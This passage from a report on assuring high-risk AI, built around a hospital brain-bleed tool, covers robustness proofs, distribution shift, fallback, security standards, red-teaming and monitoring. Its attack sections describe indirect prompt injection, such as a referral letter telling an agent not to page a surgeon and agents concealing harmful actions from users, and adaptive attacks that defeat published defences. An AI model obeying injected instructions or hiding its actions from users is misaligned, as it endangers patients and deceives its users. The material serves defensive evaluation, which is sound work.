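One way to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the result is to replace each pixel with a range of values and calculate the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. For example, a tool might read two pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, compute the score 2a − b = 0.9, and flag any image that scores above 0.7. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05 in either direction, the score must lie between 0.75 and 1.05, so the tool will always flag the image. If each can change by up to 0.1, the score could drop to 0.6 and the proof fails. In a large network, the calculated ranges become wider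 than the true ones as they pass through the layers, so the proof may fail even if no allowed change would alter the result.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), part of an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, covers how to select, apply and manage such methods. A reviewer who receives a proof should ask which scans it covers and how large ε is. A new scanner, or a shift of a few millimetres in the position of the patient's head, can change many pixels by more than any ε for which the provider could produce a proof. The proof also shows only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the tool misses a thin bleed on a scan, a valid proof may show that it will also miss the bleed on every slightly altered copy.

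Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose the provider ranks the tool's scores for 199 known bleeds and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next bleed is exchangeable with those 199, meaning that every ordering of the 200 is equally likely, it has an equal chance of taking any of the 200 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The method is attractive because this argument works for any model, however bad.

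The guarantee of 95 per cent detection no longer holds when the new cases differ from the old ones. If scanner B's share of bleeds rises after the provider sets the threshold, detection can fall well below 95 per cent. Detection on scanner B may have been below 95 per cent from the start, because the guarantee is an average across scanners.

A threshold can still work after conditions change, but the evidence for this has to come from a new measurement rather than the theorem. *CARE* (2026) uses conformal methods to limit omissions in medical summaries. When thresholds set on one dataset were used on another, violations stayed within the 15 per cent limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5 per cent in the remaining case. The original thresholds were cautious enough to absorb most of the change. *CARE* still advises users to recalibrate for each new setting, which is right because nobody knows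 in advance whether the thresholds will be cautious enough.

### Two experiments from 2020

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which conditions change as they do in practice, between hospitals, cameras, countries or users. A model trained on one of these datasets to recognise tumours in tissue slides was right on 93.2 per cent of new slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but on 70.3 per cent of slides from another hospital.

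They then tried three training methods meant to help models cope with such changes. On the slides, all three scored lower than ordinary training. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where one method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56 to 70 per cent, far below the overall average of 92.2 per cent.

*WILDS* uses datasets chosen for their large drops in performance, so it is evidence of how bad a shift can be, but not of how often shifts do harm. It leaves out several real shifts that were examined and caused no appreciable drop, including new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars.

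D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models with nearly identical scores on ordinary tests can perform very differently under changed conditions, so even a careful provider can be surprised. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the copies varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

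D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and do equally well on the usual test, and chance determines which one training produces. They also found it in medicine, where ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. A provider that retrains the hospital tool with the same code and scans therefore has a new tool, and should repeat the tests under changed conditions even if its accuracy on the usual test hasn't changed.

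### Has scale reduced the problem?

Larger models trained on more data often do better under changed conditions. In the 2020 experiments, a bigger classifier with far more training data got 55.5 per cent of the pixelated images right, while the standard one got 19.7 per cent. But the bigger classifier's copies still varied much more on damaged images than on clean ones. Recent studies give little reason to think that size alone will close the gap.

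In medicine, *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that large models trained on patient records routinely perform worse when moved to another institution. In tests on tissue images, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found that mid-sized models were the most robust, and that models with over a billion parameters were no better and sometimes worse. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) found that a larger pretraining dataset gave no advantage at a hospital held out of training, but that training the model to ignore practices specific to each hospital raised the AUC by 2.3 points. That gain is more encouraging than the *WILDS* results, although it was measured at only one hospital.

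General-purpose models show a similar pattern. Saxena and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and robustness to damaged images. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes large vision models that set records on public tests of distribution shift, but its developers found that models that did well on public benchmarks did not reliably do well in internal evaluations.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) trained small language models on real prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared their responses with those of models trained on prompts from the new setting. Across 192 changes of setting, the models trained on the old setting lost 73 per cent of comparisons. When the group of users changed, a model with 7 billion parameters lost 88 per cent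 and one with 14 billion lost 89 per cent.

Losing a comparison doesn't mean that a model's answer was wrong, since both answers may have been good enough. The size of a shift may not predict how much harm it does. By one measure of overlap, prompts differed slightly more between periods than between groups of users, yet the models lost 44 per cent of comparisons across periods and 87 per cent across groups.

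In these size comparisons, the language models and the models that answer questions about images had at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. A provider that cites its model's size as evidence of robustness should still have to demonstrate that robustness on the buyer's own cases.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

A tool that can't handle every change may still be able to detect cases it wasn't built for. A detector might measure how far a new scan lies from the training scans and reject it if that distance is too large. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* offers some support for this idea, as it found that prediction errors rose as patients became less similar to those in the development data.

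To test a detector of unfamiliar scans, the provider should mix ordinary scans with several unfamiliar kinds, including some that were not used to tune it. The provider should measure both the share of unfamiliar scans the detector catches and the share of ordinary scans it wrongly rejects. If 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest will reject 585 scans, of which 495 are ordinary. Staff may soon learn to ignore a detector that is wrong this often.

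Other detectors compare whole batches of cases. Subasri and colleagues compared their model's outputs for earlier and later patients, which requires no correct answers. The detector picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and these changes coincided with a fall of 0.12 in AUC for patients with respiratory disease. It did not react when two hospitals upgraded their test for heart damage, perhaps because the upgrade made little difference to the model. It also found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, though it did for April 2020. A detector that averages over a long period can miss a bad month, so the choice of period needs testing too. (Watching for drift after release raises further problems.)

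### Refusal, handover, fallback and recovery

Resilience also depends on what happens after the tool fails or receives a case it can't handle. A tool with mediocre accuracy on a new scanner may do little harm if it rejects the scans and a radiologist reads them promptly.

A tool that can refuse to assess a scan needs a threshold for doing so. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, used 2,960 scans to examine whether a brain-bleed tool's confidence score could be used to set one. The provider should report, for a range of thresholds, how many scans the tool refuses and how many bleeds it misses among the rest. As with unreadable scans, it should count the refused patients in the results. The new Epic tool withholds its score during the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded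 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the study by Wong and colleagues. The tool caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or 42 per cent of all cases.

For handover to work, someone has to notice the refused case and have time for it. The provider and hospital can test this by adding unfamiliar scans to a simulated shift without warning and timing how long each waits before a radiologist opens it. The test should include a period when the tool refuses many scans at once. If it refuses 30 and the radiologist reads six an hour, the last patient waits five hours for a reading even if no more scans arrive.

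Fault injection can show whether the queue returns to order of arrival when the tool fails. Besides a complete breakdown, testers should simulate faults that staff may not notice, such as a slow server or one that returns the same score for every scan. They can then check that an alarm went off and that no scans were lost. The faults tested should include past failures of similar products.

Recovery time should run until patients' waits are back to normal, not just until the server restarts. Suppose a fault stops the queue for two hours, five scans arrive each hour, and the radiologist can read six. Ten scans pile up, and the backlog shrinks by only one an hour, so recovery takes 12 hours from the start of the fault. A recovery test should also confirm that the restored tool has the right version and threshold, and that it scores the scans that arrived while it was down.

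### Shifts that nobody foresaw

All these tests cover changes that somebody imagined, but the dangerous change may be one that nobody imagined. No amount of testing can rule this out. Koh and colleagues accept that models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts".

Providers usually respond by narrowing their claims. The hospital tool's provider might claim only that it works for adult patients on six listed scanner models and refuses all other scans. The provider can test both claims. If 2 per cent of bleeds fall outside these limits and the tool refuses 80 per cent of those, it processes at most 0.4 per cent of all bleeds outside its limits. The hospital can also treat a planned change, such as buying a seventh scanner model, as a reason to test the tool before the change affects patients.

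The reply works well only for changes that are visible in the input. The 80 per cent figure comes from unfamiliar scans that the testers chose, so the detector might miss an entirely new kind more often. Operating limits also can't help when scans look normal but their meaning has changed, as when radiologists adopt a new definition of a bleed. A provider can also narrow its claim until it is easy to support but of little use to a hospital with old scanners and unusual patients.

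The hospital therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on recognising the change, such as the limit on how long any unflagged scan may wait. Keeping to that limit takes radiologists' time on every shift, including the many when the tool is working well.

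## Tests against deliberate attack

Unlike a change of scanner, an attack is designed to make the hospital tool fail. An attacker searches for inputs on which the tool fails and reuses the ones that work. A low miss rate on ordinary scans therefore doesn't limit how many bleeds the tool will miss on deliberately altered scans.

Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough for someone who wants to copy patient records. Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance than 63 per cent, but repeatedly sending the hospital tool the same altered scan will only produce the same score.

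The defender can reduce an attacker's overall chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If the system locks the attacker out after five tries, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Evidence that the lockout works can therefore be as useful as evidence of a lower success rate per try.

### Kinds of attack

| Attack | Hospital example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Someone relabels training scans so that the tool learns to ignore a type of bleed | The origin of each batch, the people who could change labels, and the results of spot checks |
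| Poisoned model | The provider builds on a free pre-trained model that someone has tampered with | The source and hash of the model, and tests of it before use |
| Misleading input | Someone alters a scan slightly so that its score falls below the threshold | Tests on altered scans, with the attacker's assumed knowledge |
| Theft of data or model | Someone uses the tool's scores to work out whose scans it was trained on, or to build a copy | Leakage tests, limits on queries, and access logs |
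| Hidden instructions | A referral letter contains text that tells an AI agent not to page the surgeon | Red-team results for the agent, and a list of its permitted actions |
| Weak supplier | An attacker gets in through the company that maintains the image software | An inventory of components, and security checks on each supplier |

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types them into the system. The bleed detector reads only images, so instructions hidden in a letter cannot affect it, but an agent that reads referral notes is exposed. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools for such attacks.

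### A European draft as a map of the evidence

A reviewer can use prEN 18282, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI, to check whether a provider's security evidence has gaps. The May 2026 draft, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers, in order, the system's circumstances and assets, its vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them, the resulting risks, the measures against them, and tests and documentation. For each main class of attack, it groups the measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control the attack.

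For the hospital tool, one line through this map might start with the labelled training scans as the asset. The vulnerability is that a contractor can change labels without anyone checking, and the threat is that someone relabels thin bleeds as healthy. The provider could then take these measures:

- prevent: a second person approves every change of label;
- detect: staff compare a sample of labels with the original radiologists' reports;
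- respond: the team stops training and sets the suspect batch aside;
- resolve: it restores the labels from a dated copy and retrains the tool;
- control: the hospital limits how long any unflagged scan may wait.

To test the detection measure, the provider could change 100 labels in a copy of the data and count how many the staff find. It might decide beforehand that they must find at least 95 of them. If the provider has many prevention measures but none under "detect", the gap is easy to see.

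New weights, new data and new suppliers should all trigger new tests. A newly published attack should too, because it can invalidate an old security result even if the tool hasn't changed.

Another part covers what the attacker is assumed to know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything inside the model, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. For the hospital tool, these might be a thief with a copy of the weights, an employee who can read the scores, and an outsider who sees only the order of the queue. Testing against the outsider reveals little about what the thief could do.

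The documentation part covers the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, along with the instructions for use.

Reviewers will want more detail than the draft gives on acceptance criteria for tests and on threats specific to generative AI. The acceptance criteria take up a fraction of a page, so providers will probably set most of their own pass marks. The generative AI threats get about a page at most, without the five-part division used for the other classes of attack. The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so a provider could follow all of it and still run the tool on a server with a guessable password. The reviewer therefore needs separate evidence about the server and the network.

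Providers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify this in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a young field, but the justifications deserve a close reading. Following the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and because it is still a draft, it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### ETSI's standard and NIST's drafts

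ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has already finished a standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It applies to deployed AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. It also sets duties for the organisations that operate a system, so the hospital would have to test the tool before deployment, keep logs and, like the provider, publish a policy on how outsiders can report weaknesses.

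Many of the standard's provisions are easy to check. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they hand over and document where public training data came from, ideally with the web address and date. Anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it. But the standard requires security testing without specifying how many attempts testers should make or how many may succeed.

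The ETSI standard recommends ("should") but does not require ("shall") that organisations treat major updates as new releases and use independent testers. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes the first of these as a requirement. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells security testing. A buyer who wants either should put it in the contract.

NIST's work is mostly still in draft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This gives red teams a shared vocabulary, without which two teams can give the same attack different names. NIST says this edition focuses on attacks on agents. It is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

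Another project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI. The hospital tool would come under predictive AI, for which NIST issued an annotated outline in January 2026. NIST now uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is. NIST is also drafting a voluntary Cyber AI Profile, which, according to KPMG, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing.

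For now, a reviewer can use ETSI's standard as a checklist of duties, prEN 18282 to trace each threat to a measure and a test, and NIST's taxonomy to name the attacks. The reviewer still needs a good account of what happened when skilled people attacked the system.

### What a red-team report has to contain

A report that experts could not break a system is useless to a reviewer who doesn't know what the experts tried. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a usable report. It describes a public competition that invited people to attack agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

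| Item | What the report should state | The competition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The parts and attacks included, and anything off limits | 41 scenarios with hidden instructions in outside content |
| Access | What the testers could see and knew beforehand | They saw the conversation and knew which action to trigger, but not which model they faced |
| Skill | The testers' experience and tools | 464 people of mixed experience, with a few skilled ones contributing a large share |
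| Time | Days of work and budget | Three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes |
| Attempts | Every try, including those the testers abandoned | 271,588, after removing duplicates |
| Success rate | The successes and the rule for counting them | 8,648 successes, or 0.5 to 8.5 per cent depending on the model |
| Version | The exact version, settings and active safeguards | 13 models, most with extended reasoning switched off |
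| Fixes and retest | What changed, and whether the attacks still worked | Developers received attacks on their own models, and the organisers planned quarterly rounds |

The definition of a successful attack can change a test's result considerably. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important deadline as read and gave the user a harmless-looking summary of the inbox. The attack would have counted as a failure if the agent had told the user what it had done.

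The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack many times before submitting it for scoring, and they submitted 67,634. The overall success rate was 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Even the lowest rate for any model, 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, would mean about 100 different working attacks if that model received an average share of the attempts.

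Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. That claim seems too strong, because the attack success rates average over novices as well as experts, and a better attack developed later could succeed more often.

Newer models have since replaced the ones at both ends of the ranking. The competition ran several more times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest, with prizes, to attack agents inside the software that customers use. Its results should be more useful to a buyer than results for a model tested without that software.

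For the hospital agent, the last row of the table deserves the most attention. If the provider fixed a weakness by blocking the exact text of one attack, a slightly reworded version may still work. The retest should give the original testers time to try to get around the fix.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed collection of old attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence. Their automated methods generated an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to generate better ones. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

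Adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Fixed attacks beat this defence as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks beat it more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks failed 71 per cent of the time.

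Attackers did better when they knew how the defence worked. MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions, failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95 per cent of the time against one who knew exactly how it worked. A secret design may leak, so providers should give red teams the design of the defence.

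These percentages are much higher than the competition's 0.5 to 8.5 per cent partly because they measure the share of targets broken rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. If testers try 100 attacks on each of 50 targets and exactly one works on each, they succeed in 1 per cent of attempts but break every target. Nasr and colleagues report that their human attackers together broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69 per cent. That was in 2025, and automated attackers may have caught up since.

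Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget, which a prankster in the hospital would not have. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results are a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate on a fixed test, but not to remove the filter. A fixed collection of attacks is also still useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability.

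### What "no successful attack" supports

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on the hospital agent and none works. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule puts the success rate of similar attempts below 0.3 per cent. The test cannot rule out a rate just under that limit, which would give a second team about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once in another 1,000 attempts. It also does not measure how often a team with better ideas would succeed.

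Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". Vassilev (2025) goes further in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, arguing from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. NIST, where Vassilev works, presented the proof in June 2026 as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

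The theorem seems too weak to support that conclusion. The statement it proves unverifiable is about how long a program must be to produce a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would also stop every attack, though it would be useless in practice. Vassilev argues more convincingly that modern models accept such long inputs that nobody could test every possible one, so defenders should keep searching for new attacks and updating their safeguards.

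A test that finds no successful attack can still support a narrower claim. For example, four experienced testers who could see the tool's scores but not its weights might each spend 15 working days on version 2.3 without pushing the score of any scan with a bleed below the threshold. This suggests that such an attack would take similar people more than 60 working days in total. That is more reassuring if the likely attacker is a bored employee than if it is a criminal group that could develop the attack once and use it in 200 hospitals.

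The provider can strengthen the claim by secretly planting ten known weaknesses before the test. If the testers find nine of these, their failure to find any others is some evidence that few exist, but it is very weak evidence if they find only two.

It is often easier to limit what a successful attack can do. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to give a system only the permissions it needs. Hidden instructions cannot make the hospital agent open another patient's record or mark a scan as read if its permissions don't allow either action. Engineers can verify those permissions by conventional means, without predicting how the model will respond to every letter.

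### Reporting and repairing weaknesses

A red-team exercise lasts for days or weeks, but outsiders may find weaknesses at any time. The disclosure policy that ETSI requires gives them somewhere to report these weaknesses. Woolslayer advises organisations to state which systems the policy covers, what response researchers can expect, and what legal protection they have if they act in good faith.

A provider may have no reports because its product is secure or because nobody reads the messages sent to its reporting address. The reviewer can send a harmless test report and time the reply.

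Repair records show how long a known weakness stays dangerous. Suppose a researcher reports a weakness on 1 March, the provider releases a fix on 21 March, and a hospital installs it on 5 May. The provider can claim a repair time of 20 days, but the hospital was exposed for 65 days after the report. A median repair time can also hide the worst cases. If a provider fixed nine weaknesses in ten days each and has left a tenth open for a year, its median is still ten days. The records should therefore include the date of each report, fix, installation and retest, along with every weakness that remains open.

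A weakness in the model itself is hard to repair quickly. If the provider retrains the hospital tool to resist altered scans, it must repeat the performance tests. Meanwhile, the provider needs a temporary remedy, such as accepting only scans sent directly from the hospital's scanners. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot provide an update.

### Whether to publish the details

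Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attack methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous, because developers would keep releasing defences that only appear to work. Publishing attack methods also lets outsiders check a red team's claims and other developers test their own products before criminals attack them.

The main argument against publishing a working attack is that attackers can copy it faster than defenders can repair every system. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several families of models, so details about one product can endanger others. If the details came out with the fix, a hospital that took six weeks to install it would be exposed for most of that time. Published attacks also become less useful as tests, since developers can train their models to resist those examples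 and little else.

As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, an openly available model, that had not worked on any of the closed models. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. This reduces the risk for closed models, but Qwen users are exposed to the published attacks, and no provider can update every copy of the model.

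For the hospital tool, the provider could publish the test's scope, number of attempts and success rate immediately, and release technical details once hospitals have installed the fix and testers have tried again and failed to break it. It should set a deadline for releasing those details in advance, because otherwise it could use a slow repair as a reason to keep the weakness secret indefinitely. An assurance body should see the working attacks from the start, under a confidentiality agreement, because it cannot judge a fix without trying them.

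## Monitoring a system in use

Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data about a system after its release, when the conditions of use may change. For example, a hospital tool that passed every test in March may be scoring images from a new scanner by June. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release are not enough, because most take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use.

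### What a plan should settle beforehand

If nobody sets a threshold before the figures arrive, staff can explain away any bad month. A monitoring plan should therefore specify the following items in advance, shown here for the hospital tool.

| Item | Entry for the hospital tool |
|---|---|
| Measures | The share of bleeds flagged, the share of healthy scans flagged, and how long unflagged bleeds wait |
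| Data sources | The tool's log, the radiologists' reports, and later scans of the same patients |
| Sampling | Every bleed in the reports, plus 50 scans a month that a second radiologist reads without seeing the flag |
| Thresholds | Five missed bleeds in a month, or one unflagged bleed that waits more than an hour |
| Person who acts | The head of radiology, with a named deputy for nights and holidays |
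| Action | Review the missed scans within two days, and switch the tool off if the cause remains unclear |

The last two rows are the easiest to neglect. A participant in a NIST workshop complained that there was no clear plan for what to do after someone detected an anomaly. The head of radiology also needs the authority to switch the tool off without first persuading the provider.

Other participants warned that people under pressure to improve a number may find ways to do so without improving the system, and that organisations tend to measure whatever is easiest to collect. The hospital can record the server's uptime to the second, but this won't show whether the system is missing bleeds.

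### What each kind of data misses

Input monitoring compares the cases a system now receives with a reference set, usually the cases the provider tested it on. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts cases into groups and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) across them, where e is a group's share of the reference cases and a is its share now. If scanner B's share of scans rises from 5 to 30 per cent and scanner A supplies the rest, the index is 0.25 × ln(0.30/0.05) − 0.25 × ln(0.70/0.95), or about 0.52. Analysts often treat an index above 0.25 as a large shift.

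The index measures how much the inputs have changed, which can be very different from how much harm the change does. The tool often misses thin bleeds, so if they rise from 5 to 20 per cent of all bleeds, its overall miss rate can more than double. But only 2 per cent of scans show any bleed, so thin bleeds rise only from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of scans, and the index is about 0.004. Software using the index would therefore report nothing unusual, even if it could recognise every thin bleed.

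Tracking more inputs helps only up to a point, because each additional input can trigger false alarms. A hospital that tracks 40 inputs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, should expect an average of two false alarms a month.

User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they mostly concern failures that users can see. A radiologist notices a false alarm as soon as she opens the scan, but when the tool misses a bleed, the scan stays in its ordinary place in the queue and she may not think to report anything. Participants in NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Fewer complaints may also mean that staff have given up on getting an answer.

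Logs are good for finding outages, delays and version changes, but they don't contain the correct answers needed to check the system's outputs. They are also often scattered across several systems. If the clocks on the scanner and the reporting software differ by ten minutes, for example, nobody can work out exactly how long a scan waited. Privacy law and promises to customers may stop a deployer from sharing its logs with the provider. An employer's logs also don't show when employees use AI services through personal accounts.

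In an audit of samples, someone establishes the correct answer for selected cases and compares it with the system's output. This can reveal errors that nobody complained about, but a simple random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. Suppose the tool leaves 8,840 of the hospital's 10,000 yearly scans unflagged, and 20 of those show a bleed. An auditor who rereads 500 unflagged scans at random can expect to find about one missed bleed. She will find more by concentrating on scans that scored just below the threshold, but she then needs to correct for this selection when she estimates the overall miss rate.

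### Why correct answers are hard to get

Outcome monitoring compares a system's outputs with what turned out to be true. It is the most direct evidence of whether the system still works, but outcomes are often not known until much later. A bank that scores loan applicants may wait years to learn who repays. If it counts defaults so far, its newest loans will look the safest, because those borrowers have had the least time to default. The bank can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for instance by the share of borrowers who miss a payment within six months. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out loans made in the past six months.

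In some cases, the operator never learns whether the model was right. The bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if the model starts to reject good applicants, the default figures won't show it. The bank could measure this error by lending to a small random share of the people it would otherwise reject, though this costs money. The hospital can compare the model's output with a radiologist's report for every scan, though the reports are not always correct.

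A system can also change the outcome by which people judge it. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent half of those cases. Only 30 patients develop sepsis, so the alert seems to be right 30 per cent of the time instead of 60. If the provider retrains the model on these records, the new version may give similar patients low scores, and doctors may then treat them too late.

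The bias can also make a system look better than it is. A radiologist who knows that the tool flagged a scan may look harder at a doubtful shadow and call it a bleed. The plan therefore has a second radiologist read some scans without seeing the flag. The hospital could run a new version of the sepsis alert for a while without showing doctors its scores, so that the scores cannot influence treatment. But once doctors rely on the alert, it is hard to justify hiding it from some of them to get an unbiased comparison.

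### How soon an alarm sounds

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to read incomes from payslips, and staff check 500 randomly chosen payslips a month. The system normally misreads 2 per cent of them, so the staff expect to find ten errors. If errors are independent and the error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k errors is:

C(500, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>500 − k</sup>

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k payslips from 500. With p = 0.02, adding this up for every k from 16 to 500 gives 4.7 per cent. If the bank sets its alarm at 16 errors, it will therefore get a false alarm in about 5 per cent of months, and has a 44 per cent chance of at least one in a year.

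With p = 0.03, the same sum gives 43 per cent. If the error rate rises by half, the alarm therefore has a 43 per cent chance of sounding in any given month and an 82 per cent chance of sounding at least once in three months. It detects larger increases much more reliably, sounding in 85 per cent of months at an error rate of 4 per cent and in more than 99 per cent at 6 per cent.

To detect a small rise reliably, the bank has to check more payslips or combine several months.

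| Payslips checked | Alarm at | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Chance of an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in one month | 16 errors | 4.7% | 43% |
| 1,000 in one month | 28 errors | 5.1% | 67% |
| 1,500 over three months | 40 errors | 4.5% | 80% |
| 2,000 in one month | 51 errors | 5.1% | 90% |

Pooling three months detects the rise about as often as three monthly checks do, and it cuts the chance of a false alarm in a quarter from 13 per cent to 4.5 per cent. But it is slower, because one month after the rise a running three-month total still includes two months from before it, and reaches 40 errors only about 22 per cent of the time. The bank can use both methods, with a high monthly threshold for sudden jumps and a pooled threshold for slow rises.

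The bank also needs to measure the normal error rate carefully. If it estimated the rate from a single month with ten errors in 500, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1 to more than 3.5 per cent. If it were 2.5 per cent, the alarm would sound in 19 per cent of months even though nothing had changed, and staff would probably learn to ignore it.

The hospital has a harder problem, because it sees only about 17 bleeds a month. If the tool normally misses 10 per cent of them, an alarm set to sound at five misses in a month will go off falsely in about 2 per cent of months. If the miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, the alarm will sound in only 24 per cent of months.

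A provider that supplies 30 such hospitals has data on about 500 bleeds a month and would quickly notice if the miss rate doubled everywhere. But if it doubled at one hospital, the combined rate would rise only from 10 to 10.3 per cent. The provider should therefore also check each hospital separately, although changes will take longer to detect that way.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They put total attendance at over 250, although the workshops they list had 33, 26 and 157 participants, which adds up to 216. They sorted what people said and wrote into six kinds of monitoring:

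- functionality (does the system still work as intended?);
- operations (is the service reliable?);
- human factors (how do people and the system affect each other?);
- security (can attackers exploit it?);
- compliance (does it follow the rules?);
- large-scale impacts (what does it do to society?).

Participants wanted standards for monitoring and had trouble finding independently assessed tools. They were unsure how to set a baseline or detect when a model had become stale. Several mentioned the cost, and one described waiting months for approval to run a field study. They disagreed about, or didn't know, who should do the monitoring and how often, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring is meant literally.

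Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people behave around deployed systems. This seems plausible, since staff who have come to trust the hospital tool can cause delays that measuring its accuracy would not reveal.

The report is better evidence of what worries practitioners than of what organisations do. NIST did not count how many organisations monitor their systems or measure how many failures monitoring catches. At the largest workshop, 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors (people could choose more than one role). The quotations come from notes, not recordings. Still, the complaints are consistent with Mirto and colleagues' finding that there is a shortage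 of research on whether evidence about AI agents stays valid over time.

### Article 72 of the AI Act

Under Article 72, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 changes, the provider of a high-risk system must set up monitoring in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, the hospital might buy a second tool that moves chest scans to the front of the same queue.

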